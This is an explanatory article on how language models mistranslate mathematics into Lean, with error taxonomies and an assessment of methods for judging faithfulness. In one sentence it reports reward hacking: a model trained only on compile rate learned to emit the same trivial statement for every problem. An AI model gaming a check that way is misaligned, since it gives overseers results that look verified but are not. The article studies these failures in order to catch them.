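# How often language models mistranslate mathematical statements into formal logic, and whether experts can catch it cheaply

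## What does a proof checker verify, and what does it leave to the reader?

Formalization is the translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a language exact enough for a computer program to check every step of a proof. These programs are called proof assistants or theorem provers, and well-known ones include Isabelle, Rocq, Metamath and Lean. For most of the field's history, people translated by hand, which was slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human labour.

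Autoformalization means having a program, today a language model, do the translation. According to Hales, it became practical in 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete formal proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

Nobody will read all 13 million lines, and nobody needs to, because the program checks them. A person does have to read the statement, which is the formal text that specifies what is being proved. If a model translates the statement wrongly, the program can still check the proof correctly, but it will be a proof of the wrong thing. Most measurements of how often this happens, and how easily an expert can catch it, use Lean and are hard to follow without some idea of how Lean works.

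### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and by Hales's account it is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started its main mathematical library, Mathlib, in 2017. By October 2026 Mathlib held nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors. A user who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from the library instead of proving it again. Human experts review additions to Mathlib. This review matters because a mistake in a definition would carry over into every statement that uses it.

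Every expression in Lean has a type, which fixes what kind of thing the expression is. The *Introduction* to the tutorial Mathematics in Lean begins with `2 + 2`, which is a number, and `2 + 2 = 4`, which is a mathematical statement and has the type `Prop`, short for proposition. The expression `2 + 2 = 5` is false but still a well-formed statement, so it also has the type `Prop`. Proofs are expressions too, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking its type.

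In Lean, the kernel checks proofs. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Writing these expressions out in full is tedious, so users call on tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and assemble it. Tactics are complicated, but whatever they assemble still has to pass the kernel, so an accidental bug in a tactic may leave the user without a proof but does not produce a false theorem. The kernel can also have bugs. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in The Lean Language Reference describe the repair of one that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. Even a kernel without bugs would not prevent wrong translations.

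A piece of Lean text compiles when Lean accepts it as well-formed and well-typed. Language models can fail at this, since a single made-up name is enough to stop a statement from compiling. *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a model translated the hypotheses of an algebra exercise correctly but wrote `simple_group` where Mathlib's name was `is_simple_group`. A false statement can still compile, as `2 + 2 = 5` does.

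Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof. The tutorial's line `theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl` states a theorem and proves it with `rfl`, which shows that both sides come to the same value. If the author replaces `rfl` with `sorry`, Lean accepts the theorem with a warning and treats it as an assumption. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives a command that lists all the assumptions behind a theorem, so a reader can detect a `sorry` even in an earlier lemma. Many benchmarks publish statements without proofs, as files of theorems that all end in `sorry`.

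### Reading a theorem

The following theorem comes from Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, with its long name shortened and its syntax brought up to date.

```
theorem sqineq (a b : ℝ) (h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

| Lean text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem sqineq` | Here is a theorem, and `sqineq` is its name. |
| `(a b : ℝ)` | Let a and b be real numbers. The colon means "has the type". |
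| `(h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2)` | Suppose that a² + b² = 2. The label `h₀` lets the proof refer to this hypothesis. |
| `: a * b ≤ 1` | Then ab ≤ 1. This is the conclusion. |
| `:= by` | The statement ends here and the proof begins. |
| `nlinarith [...]` | A tactic that derives inequalities, with three facts to start from: a², b² and (a − b)² are not negative. |

A proof on paper needs only the third fact, (a − b)² ≥ 0. It gives 2ab ≤ a² + b², and a² + b² = 2 by hypothesis, so ab ≤ 1. The tactic fails without the hints, but the language model that Zheng and colleagues tested found them by itself.

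A reader who trusts the kernel can ignore everything after `:=`, because a long or unreadable proof doesn't make the theorem less certain. The reader still has to check that everything before `:=` states the intended theorem. If the author had typed `ℕ`, the natural numbers, instead of `ℝ`, the theorem would still compile and someone could still prove it. But it would only establish that 1 ≤ 1, because the only natural numbers with a² + b² = 2 are a = b = 1.

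### Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives a more treacherous example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post of November 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The following attempt to state it is Buzzard's, slightly rearranged:

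```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The word `def` introduces a definition, so these lines name a statement without trying to prove it. The symbol `∀` means "for all" and the arrow means "implies". In words, the statement is that for every natural number n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c. The definition compiles and looks right.

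The formal statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a, b and c may all be 0. With n = 3, the equation becomes 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which is true. Setting a = 0 and b = c gives infinitely many other counterexamples for any positive exponent. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, and they could write the same line on paper and be right.

The repair is one more condition:

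```
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a * b * c ≠ 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A product of natural numbers is 0 only if one of the factors is 0, so the new condition excludes exactly the unwanted cases. The version in Mathematics in Lean includes this condition, and Mathlib's statement of the theorem requires a, b and c each to be nonzero.

The unrepaired version cannot be proved because it is false, and someone who tried to prove it would presumably soon notice the problem. But a model asked to either prove or disprove it can refute it in one line by substituting zeros. The kernel will accept that refutation as a valid disproof of a statement named `FermatsLastTheorem`.

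### The gap

Lean's kernel certifies that a given proof establishes a given formal statement, but nothing in Lean certifies that the statement means what the source meant. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean can show that somebody has proved a statement, but "not whether it is the intended statement". A better kernel could not check this either, because the source is in ordinary language and has no formal meaning to compare with until somebody has translated it.

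A formal statement is faithful if it has the same mathematical meaning as its source. A misformalization is a formal statement that compiles but is not faithful. Some misformalizations, like Buzzard's two lines, are false although the source is true. Others are easier to prove than the source. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an example from the list of questions that Paul Erdős left behind. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124 that was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and no one noticed the difference until the system produced a trivial proof.

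A translation can also be harder to prove than the original statement. Fermat could prove the case n = 4 of his Last Theorem, and it makes a reasonable textbook exercise, but a translation that leaves n free states the full theorem, which went unproved for more than three centuries. A translation may instead be a different theorem of similar difficulty. For example, given a² + b² = 2, the original might claim that ab ≤ 1 and the translation that a + b ≤ 2, which is also true and about as easy to prove.

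A mistranslation that makes a statement false is more likely to be noticed than one that makes it easier to prove. Every attempt to prove the false statement fails, so someone eventually rechecks it. When the statement is easier, the proof succeeds and seems to confirm that the translation is correct. The next section sorts the mistakes that lead to each case.

Reading the statement is also more work than the examples so far suggest, because a statement includes every definition it relies on. When Mathlib has the definitions, the reader can rely on the experts who reviewed them. When it does not, someone has to write them, and the Xena post gives two examples of how long they can be. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rests on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups,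 the theorem that every such group appears on a certain list, and the definitions behind that statement take up around 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are part of this code, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is some evidence, because the theorem would be false if a group were missing from the list. But it would not reveal a definition loose enough to let too many groups onto the list, since that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

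Lean's developers have built a procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources, including AI systems. A trusted person writes a file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and somebody else submits the proof. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions, and that several independent kernels accept it. This prevents much cheating, but The Lean Language Reference lists human error in the trusted file among the remaining risks.

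### Subtraction below zero and division by zero

Some of Lean's conventions mislead both newcomers and language models. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives the examples 8 − 20 = 0, 5 / 0 = 0, and 21 / 5 = 4, the last because division of natural numbers discards the remainder. For real numbers, division by zero also gives 0, as does the square root of −1.

The type of subtraction on natural numbers requires it to return a natural number for every pair, including 2 and 3. The designers could have chosen any value for the meaningless cases, and 0 is convenient. Buzzard gives (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c as the standard example of this convenience in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2023). If dividing by 0 gives 0, the equation holds for all real numbers with no condition on c, since both sides are 0 when c is 0. No contradiction follows, because the rule for cancelling a divisor still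 requires the divisor to be nonzero. One alternative is a logic with a third truth value for undefined statements, but Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that this would mean giving up classical logic.

These conventions are sound, and people who use Lean every day get used to them, but they can cause errors in translation. Anyone who writes 1/x on paper assumes that x is not 0, and in Lean that assumption is lost unless the translator writes it down. For example, "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false on paper but provable in Lean, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. "n − 1 < n for every natural number n" is true on paper but false in Lean, because at n = 0 it becomes 0 < 0. The result of a subtraction also depends on the type of number. Lean's *Natural numbers* shows that Lean treats a bare `5 - 10` as a subtraction of natural numbers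 and returns 0, while `(5:Int) - 10`, which specifies integers, gives −5.

### miniF2F and ProofNet

Two collections of translated problems appear in most of the measurements. The first, miniF2F, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2021, contains 488 problems at school and competition level, half for testing and half for validation. People formalized them by hand. Of these problems, 160 come from the American competitions AMC and AIME and from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 260 come from a dataset of graded exercises called MATH, and the compilers added the rest. Nearly all are algebra, number theory or inequalities. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found mismatches between the formal and informal text in more than half of the problems.

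ProofNet contains 371 exercises, mostly from undergraduate textbooks in subjects such as analysis, linear algebra, abstract algebra and topology. Each has an informal statement, an informal proof and a Lean statement written by an annotator proficient in Lean. A later corrected version is called ProofNet#. Azerbayev and colleagues print a sample entry that asks for a proof that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p) for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version requires only that p be a natural number, so it can be proved by taking p = 5. Since 5 does not divide 312, the subgroup contains only the identity, and that subgroup is normal in every group.

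## What kinds of mistakes do models make when they translate statements?

Euclid proved that for every natural number n there is a prime larger than n. A faithful Lean version is short:

```
theorem primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `∃` means "there is", `∧` means "and", and `p.Prime` means that p is prime. The proof requires an insight, which in modern form is that every prime factor of n! + 1 is larger than n. The versions in the following table also compile, but most of them have trivial proofs.

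| Lean statement | What changed | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p` | Primality is missing. | Easier: p = n + 1 works. |
| `∃ p : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p` | "For all" and "there is" have swapped places. | Impossible: one prime would have to exceed every number, including itself. |
| `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime → n < p` | "Implies" stands in place of "and". | Easier: p = 4 works for every n. |
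| `∀ n : ℕ, n < 0 → ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p` | There is an extra hypothesis, n < 0. | Easier: no natural number is below 0, so there is nothing to prove. |
| `∀ n : ℕ, True` | `True` stands in place of the conclusion. | Easier: `True` holds by definition. |
| `∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p ∧ p ≤ 2 * n` | The prime must also be at most 2n. | Harder: this is Bertrand's postulate. |

The version with "implies" is probably the hardest to notice. In logic, an implication with a false premise is true, so "if 4 is prime, then n < 4" holds for every n because 4 is not prime. The version with n < 0 is vacuous because its hypothesis can never hold, so any conclusion would follow.

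Some deviations are harmless. Replacing n < p with n ≤ p weakens the claim for any single n, but if the claim holds for all n, applying it to n + 1 recovers the original.

A translation can also be a different theorem of similar difficulty. One miniF2F problem is to find x when √(x + √(x + √(x + ⋯))) = 9, with the roots nested forever. Ospanov and colleagues show a translation by Herald, a model built for translation, that has only four roots and puts the number 9 inside the innermost one. The answer is still 72, but the problem no longer involves a limit.

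Real examples of each kind of mistake are easy to find. Several of the examples below come from benchmarks where people wrote or approved the Lean text, so people make these mistakes too.

### Missing conditions

A missing condition can make a statement easier or harder to prove, depending on where it belonged. If it was part of the conclusion, there is less to prove. ProofNet's exercise on groups with 312 elements became trivial this way, when the translation dropped the word "prime" from the conclusion. If the condition was a hypothesis, the proof can no longer use it, so there is more to prove, and the statement may even become false.

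ProofNet also contains Exercise 3.8 from Axler's linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, the exercise is to prove that V has a subspace U that meets the null space of T only in 0 and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional. The theorem is still true without this condition, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it essential. Mathlib assumes the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space works as U. The Lean version is unfaithful, but only mildly, because it states a more general theorem than Axler's. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also write that omissions typically make a problem easier, which is true when part of the conclusion is omitted but not when a hypothesis is.

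Other missing hypotheses are more serious because they can make the statement false. CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, includes a competition problem about 997 points in the plane. The task is to prove that the pairs of points have at least 1991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement was false. The CombiBench team later added the condition.

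The effect reverses again when the missing condition belongs inside a hypothesis. FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level, includes a problem about a sequence in which the terms a_d, over all divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ for every positive n. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. In the Lean version, the hypothesis covers every natural number, including 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the hypothesis requires an empty sum, which is 0, to equal 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence satisfies this, so the statement is vacuous.

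Extra hypotheses are usually less serious. The miniF2F version of a 1990 AIME problem had three that ruled out zero denominators. Ospanov and colleagues removed them because the contest problem did not include them and the theorem holds without them. A prover then has to show that the denominators are nonzero, which makes the problem harder.

### Dropped parts and wrong answers

In Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs. The miniF2F version contains only the inequality. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the second part and left the prover to find the condition for equality, the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B no longer produced a correct proof.

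Translations of maximum and minimum problems also often leave out part of the problem. An AMC problem from 2000 asks for the maximum of an expression in three nonnegative integers with sum 12, and the answer is 112. The original miniF2F statement claims only that the expression is at most 112. To say that 112 is the maximum, it would also have to claim that some such integers reach 112, as 4, 4 and 4 do.

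Questions are also awkward to translate because a theorem has to state its answer. A model that translates "for which x does this inequality hold?" must solve the problem first or leave the answer out. On a problem from the 1960 olympiad, Herald supplied the answer x < 11/2. The correct answer is −1/2 ≤ x < 45/8 with x ≠ 0.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, met the same difficulty when they formalized 430 exercises from Dummit and Foote's graduate textbook *Abstract Algebra*. One exercise asks for the order of each element of the integers modulo 12. GPT-5 wrote the answers into the theorem, so a prover only has to confirm them. Lee and colleagues preferred to leave each answer as a `sorry` placeholder for the prover to fill in. A prover can then give "the order of i" as the answer for element i and finish the proof in one line, so they wrote a separate script to check that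 submitted answers are of the intended kind.

### Wrong types and truncated subtraction

A wrong type changes what the arithmetic means. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example that asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, and the Lean version looks like a direct transcription:

```
theorem omni_theorem_2926 : IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5 := by sorry
```

The formal statement doesn't specify the type of n, so Lean defaults to the natural numbers, where division discards the remainder. Then 1/2 is 0, and n/9 is positive only when n is at least 9. The smallest such n is 9, so the theorem is false.

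Subtraction of natural numbers causes similar trouble. One FormalMATH problem compares the set M of all numbers a² + 1 with the set N of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, and Lean replaces any negative difference between natural numbers with 0. The expression for N then equals 5 when b is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which is a proper subset of M.

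Truncated subtraction can also change an exponent. Part of an exercise in Dummit and Foote is to show that, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² is not congruent to 1 modulo pⁿ. When n = 1, the exponent on paper is 1/p, which makes no sense here, so a reader ignores that case. In Lean, 1 − 2 is 0, so the exponent is p⁰ = 1 and the claim becomes that 1 + p is not congruent to 1 modulo p, which is false for every p. The AI system Aristotle found the counterexample n = 1, p = 3, and Lee and colleagues added the condition n ≥ 2. They blame the textbook rather than the translation, which followed the printed exercise closely. That is fair, although the printed exercise would mislead hardly any readers.

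### Wrong library concepts

A translator may pick a Mathlib definition that has the right name but the wrong meaning. In one miniF2F problem, the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3, and the task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version writes the cube root as r to the power 1/3. This is correct for positive r, but for negative r Mathlib's definition, which comes from complex numbers, gives half the cube root of the absolute value, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1 rather than −2. Some negative numbers therefore satisfy the hypothesis, but the conclusion fails for them because their cubes are negative. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement has a counterexample, and their corrected benchmark explicitly defines the school version of the root.

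Ammanamanchi and colleagues report a similar confusion over integrals. An exercise asks for an indefinite integral, whose answer ends in the usual "+ C". The Lean version uses `∫ x, f x`, which looks the same but means the definite integral over the whole real line. The Lean statement therefore equates a single number with an expression that still contains x and C.

Models also fail on concepts that Mathlib fully supports. Lee and colleagues give an exercise about discrete valuation rings, a standard kind of ring in number theory and geometry. Five models failed to produce a translation that compiles. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced one that did, but it left out the defining property of such a ring and had the wrong quantifiers. Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to copy the words when they don't understand the mathematics.

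### Contradictory hypotheses

Any theorem can be proved from hypotheses that contradict each other, and a small mistake in translation can create such a contradiction. An olympiad problem in CombiBench concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. An early Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no natural number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and it counts as a period of every word because moving a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives the contradiction and concludes the theorem from it, without using any facts about words. The fix is to apply the requirement only to positive numbers below N.

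In another of their examples, the source has increasing numbers a₁ < a₂ < ⋯ < aₙ and defines aₙ₊₁ as a₁. The Lean version requires the whole sequence, including aₙ₊₁, to increase, so aₙ₊₁ must be both larger than a₁ and equal to it.

### How common each kind is

Few people have counted these mistakes by kind. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts sort the failures of three 2025 models on the test half of miniF2F. Two of them, Herald and Kimina, are specialized translation models, and the third, o4-mini, is a general model from OpenAI. Each column of the table breaks down one model's failures by kind, including translations that did not compile.

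| Kind of failure | Herald | Kimina | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 7.5% | 28.6% | 80.4% |
| Wrong, missing or incomplete statement | 17.5% | 57.1% | 6.5% |
| Maximum or minimum wrongly formalized | 16.3% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Wrong type | 16.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete assumptions | 12.5% | 0 | 2.2% |
| Extra assumptions | 3.8% | 7.1% | 0 |
| Other, mostly by topic (digits, finite sets, sequences) | 26.3% | 0 | 4.3% |

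These figures are a rough guide at best, because Kimina's percentages could come from as few as 14 failures and the largest class could include almost any kind of error. Still, the models clearly fail in different ways. Lean rejects most of o4-mini's failed translations, so nobody could mistake them for correct ones, while more than nine in ten of Herald's failures compile.

Lee and colleagues ran a much larger study. They ran five models once on each of the 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote, then searched the output for eleven suspicious patterns, mostly signs that the model had left part of the statement untranslated. The table gives the total count for each pattern across the five models, except that the paper reports one combined count for the two patterns with `sorry` inside the statement.

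| Pattern | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "There is an x" with no real condition on x, such as `∃ x, True` or `∃ x, x = x` | 155 |
| `True` as the conclusion | 105 |
| `True` as the conclusion, with a completed one-word proof | 42 |
| A helper definition left as `sorry` | 20 |
| The central concept defined as `True` | 14 |
| `True` as a hypothesis, in place of a real condition | 10 |
| Leftover placeholder text, such as `some_condition` | 6 |
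| `sorry` inside the statement itself (two patterns) | 5 |
| The answer left as a free parameter | 1 |
| "P or not P" as the conclusion | 1 |

The kinds of mistakes vary by model. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 produced 85 of the 105 conclusions that are just `True`. GPT-5 and Goedel-Formalizer-V2 together produced 120 of the 155 empty existentials, and GPT-5 produced all 14 cases in which the central concept is `True`. These patterns are rare overall, appearing in 0.6% to 4.6% of a model's theorems and definitions, depending on the model.

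Most mistakes match none of the eleven patterns. To find more of them, Lee and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compare each translation with its exercise and attach labels from a fixed list. This time they included Codex, for a total of six systems, and judged all translations, including those that didn't compile. Nobody calibrated these labels against experts, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but some of the differences are very large. The judge attached "missing hypothesis" 1,639 times and "extra hypothesis" 286 times. It found the conclusion too weak 984 times and too strong 29 times. It attached "wrong quantifier" only 59 times.

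If the judge is even roughly accurate, models leave things out far more often than they add them. A missing hypothesis often makes a statement false or harder to prove. Weakening the conclusion makes the statement easier to prove, so the mistake is less likely to be noticed.

### Two ways to classify the mistakes

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed classification of these mistakes, with 28 categories based on a manual review of about 2,000 wrong translations. A competition at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, then used the classification. Systems had to decide whether a translation was faithful, find the faulty part, correct the statement and name the category of mistake, according to *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026).

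| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Logic (3) | Quantifier too strong; quantifier too weak; wrong connective |
| Objects (7) | Wrong type of object, function, operator, exponent, constant, index or order relation |
| Concepts (5) | Errors about infinity, about maxima and bounds, about the size of a set, about definite and indefinite integrals, or about geometry |
| Conditions on variables (4) | Wrong positivity condition, other bound, domain, or other condition |
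| Ranges of sums, products and index sets (2) | Shifted range; range of the wrong size |
| Premises (3) | Missing; redundant; incorrect |
| Other parts (2) | Wrong conclusion; wrong helper definition |
| Lean's own behaviour (2) | Truncation; operator precedence |

Many mistakes fit more than one category, so Wang and colleagues give specific categories priority over those that record only where the mistake is. In the prime-number example, writing "implies" instead of "and" counts as a wrong connective, even though the mistake is in the conclusion. The categories for premises, conclusions and helper definitions are used only for mistakes that fit no other category.

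Wang and colleagues also publish counts, in which missing premises are the most common mistake at 13.8%. They had Claude Sonnet 4 insert mistakes into correct translations, so the counts reflect which mistakes that model could insert and still get past the compiler and a second check, not how often models make each mistake when they translate.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort translation mistakes, which they call fidelity issues, into only four classes. Their taxonomy also covers evaluation loopholes and the ageing of benchmarks. The table below matches the four fidelity classes to the nearest groups in FormalRx.

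| Fault taxonomy | What it contains | Nearest groups in FormalRx |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Missing, extra or wrong conditions; oversimplified problems | Premises; conditions on variables |
| Formalization | Wrongly translated premises or goals; dropped parts; contradictory hypotheses | Logic; premises; conclusion |
| Domain and definition | Wrong type; wrong Mathlib concept; misuse of the library | Objects; concepts; helper definitions |
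| Lean encoding | Truncated subtraction; division by zero; conversion between number types | Lean's own behaviour |

Each scheme has gaps that the other fills. FormalRx has a category for operator precedence, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not list. Ospanov and colleagues found that an error of this kind, a missing pair of parentheses, had made a miniF2F inequality about a product unprovable. But FormalRx has no category for contradictory hypotheses. The impossible condition n < 0 in the prime-number example would most naturally count as a wrong bound on a variable, and so would the condition n > 5. The condition n > 5 is harmless, since a prime larger than 6 is also larger than every smaller number, but n < 0 makes the theorem worthless. FormalRx classifies errors by the change to the text, not by its effect on the proof, so it is more useful for repairing a statement than for judging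 whether its proof is worth anything.

The boundaries between categories are also uncertain in both schemes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list dropping part of a question under formalization in their overview but under specification in their detailed definitions. Wang and colleagues spot-checked 200 labelled mistakes and judged 196 of the labels correct. Most of the other four were borderline cases between similar categories, such as wrong type and wrong domain.

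### Mistakes on the page and mistakes elsewhere

Neither scheme separates mistakes that a reader can see in the statement from those that depend on a definition elsewhere, a distinction that matters to the person checking. Anyone who reads Lean can spot swapped quantifiers, "implies" in place of "and", a conclusion that is just `True`, or an impossible bound such as n < 0. Readers can spot dropped parts and missing conditions only by comparing the statement with the source. The Lean version of the olympiad inequality, for example, looks complete unless the reader remembers that the original problem also asks about equality.

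Wrong types fall in between. The reader can see the minus sign in b² − 4b + 5, but it is a problem only if b is a natural number rather than an integer, and the type may be declared several lines earlier. In the example with 1/2 < n/9, the type isn't written at all, so the reader has to know which one Lean assumes.

Readers can't see the remaining mistakes unless they know the relevant definition. The expression r^(1/3) doesn't show how Mathlib treats negative numbers. The problem about periodic words looks right to anyone who hasn't considered whether 0 is a period, and the problem about divisors looks right to anyone who doesn't know how Mathlib defines the divisors of 0.

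Matrix inverses can cause the same kind of mistake, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as 0. On paper, A⁻¹ = B⁻¹ implies A = B, because writing A⁻¹ assumes that the inverse exists. In Lean this is false, since any two singular matrices of the same size both have the inverse 0. The type of the entries also matters. A matrix of integers with determinant 2 has no inverse with integer entries, so Lean gives it the inverse 0, while the same matrix over the rational numbers has its ordinary inverse.

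Helper definitions are easier to check than Mathlib definitions because they are usually in the same file as the theorem. When GPT-5 defined a central concept as `True`, the theorem below it could look correct because it used the right name, but a reader who scrolled up would see the problem at once. With a Mathlib definition, the reader must first suspect that it differs from the textbook's, then look it up unless they already know it.

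## How is a translation judged to be right or wrong?

Researchers judge translations in six main ways. Three compare the translation with the ordinary-language source, and two compare it with a reference statement, a formal version that an expert has usually written or approved. The sixth, compile rate, doesn't compare the translation with either one.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
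| Compile rate | The translation | Whether Lean accepts it |
| Text similarity | The translation and a reference statement | A score for how much the texts overlap |
| Back-translation | The translation and the source | A model's verdict on whether the translation, put back into English, matches the source |
| LLM judge | The translation and the source | A model's grade or verdict |
| Equivalence proof | The translation and a reference statement | Two proofs, or a search that failed |
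| Human review | The translation and the source | An expert's verdict |

Precision and recall describe how well a method works. Precision is the share of accepted translations that are right, and recall is the share of right translations that the method accepts.

### Compile rate and text similarity

The compile rate is the share of translations that Lean accepts with `sorry` in place of the proof. It takes little effort to measure, but it counts every misformalization as a success, because misformalizations compile by definition. It can even rank systems in the wrong order. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested models on statements from graduate textbooks. Translations by Kimina, a translation model, compiled 27.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for gpt-oss-120b, a general model prompted without examples. When translations also had to be judged faithful by an LLM, Kimina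 scored 2.3% and gpt-oss-120b scored 6.8%.

Training a model on compile rate alone gives even worse results. In *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model rewarded only when its statements compiled soon learned to write the same simple statement for every problem.

Text similarity usually means BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. It is a poor test of a mathematical translation because changing one symbol can change a statement's meaning. In the prime-number example, replacing "and" with "implies" makes the theorem trivial. A faithful version with other variable names and a different order of conditions, meanwhile, may share little text with the reference. *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from miniF2F about imaginary units called ligs, lags and lugs. The conclusion should be that 63 ligs equal 80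 lugs, or `63 * a = 80 * c`. The faulty translation ends in `80 * c = 63`, but it compiles and is similar enough to the reference to get a good BLEU score.

### Back-translation

In back-translation, one model reads only the Lean text and translates it into English. A model then decides whether this English version matches the source. Models are good at comparing two texts in the same language, but the translation into English can hide a mistake. For example, the Lean theorem about the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9 is false because n has the wrong type, but a model would naturally translate it as "the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5", which matches the source exactly. On miniF2F, human reviewers lowered a reported accuracy of 97% to about 66%.

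### A language model as judge

An LLM judge compares the Lean code directly with the source, skipping the English version. The rubric in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) is typical. The judge receives the source, the Lean code and whether the code compiled. It ignores any proof and gives a grade from 0 to 10. Code that fails to compile scores at most 3, and a translation counts as faithful only if it compiles and scores at least 9. A prompt in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) lists errors to look for, including missing or added assumptions, changed domains and changed quantifiers. It lets the judge answer "uncertain" when a diagram or definition is missing.

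Whether a translation is judged correct depends on the judge. *FormalScience* (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini and a smaller Qwen model judge the same translations. For the two strongest translation models, GPT-4.1-mini accepted the translation and Qwen rejected it in more than 95% of the disagreements, so changing the judge would change the score for the same translations. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accept a translation only if two judges from different companies both score it at least 9.

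Huang and colleagues tested the yes-or-no consistency check they used to train their model. They gave it the existing formal statements from miniF2F and ProofNet and counted how many it accepted. Then they had a language model introduce errors into statements by adding, removing or altering conditions and conclusions, and counted how many of these the check rejected.

| Judge | miniF2F: right ones accepted | miniF2F: wrong ones rejected | ProofNet: right ones accepted | ProofNet: wrong ones rejected |
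|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 92.2% | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5% | 98.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 90.8% |

Not all of the "right" statements were correct, though. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. If Huang and colleagues' copy had the same mistakes, a perfect judge would have accepted only about 68% of it. All three models accepted more than that, so they probably accepted some faulty statements.

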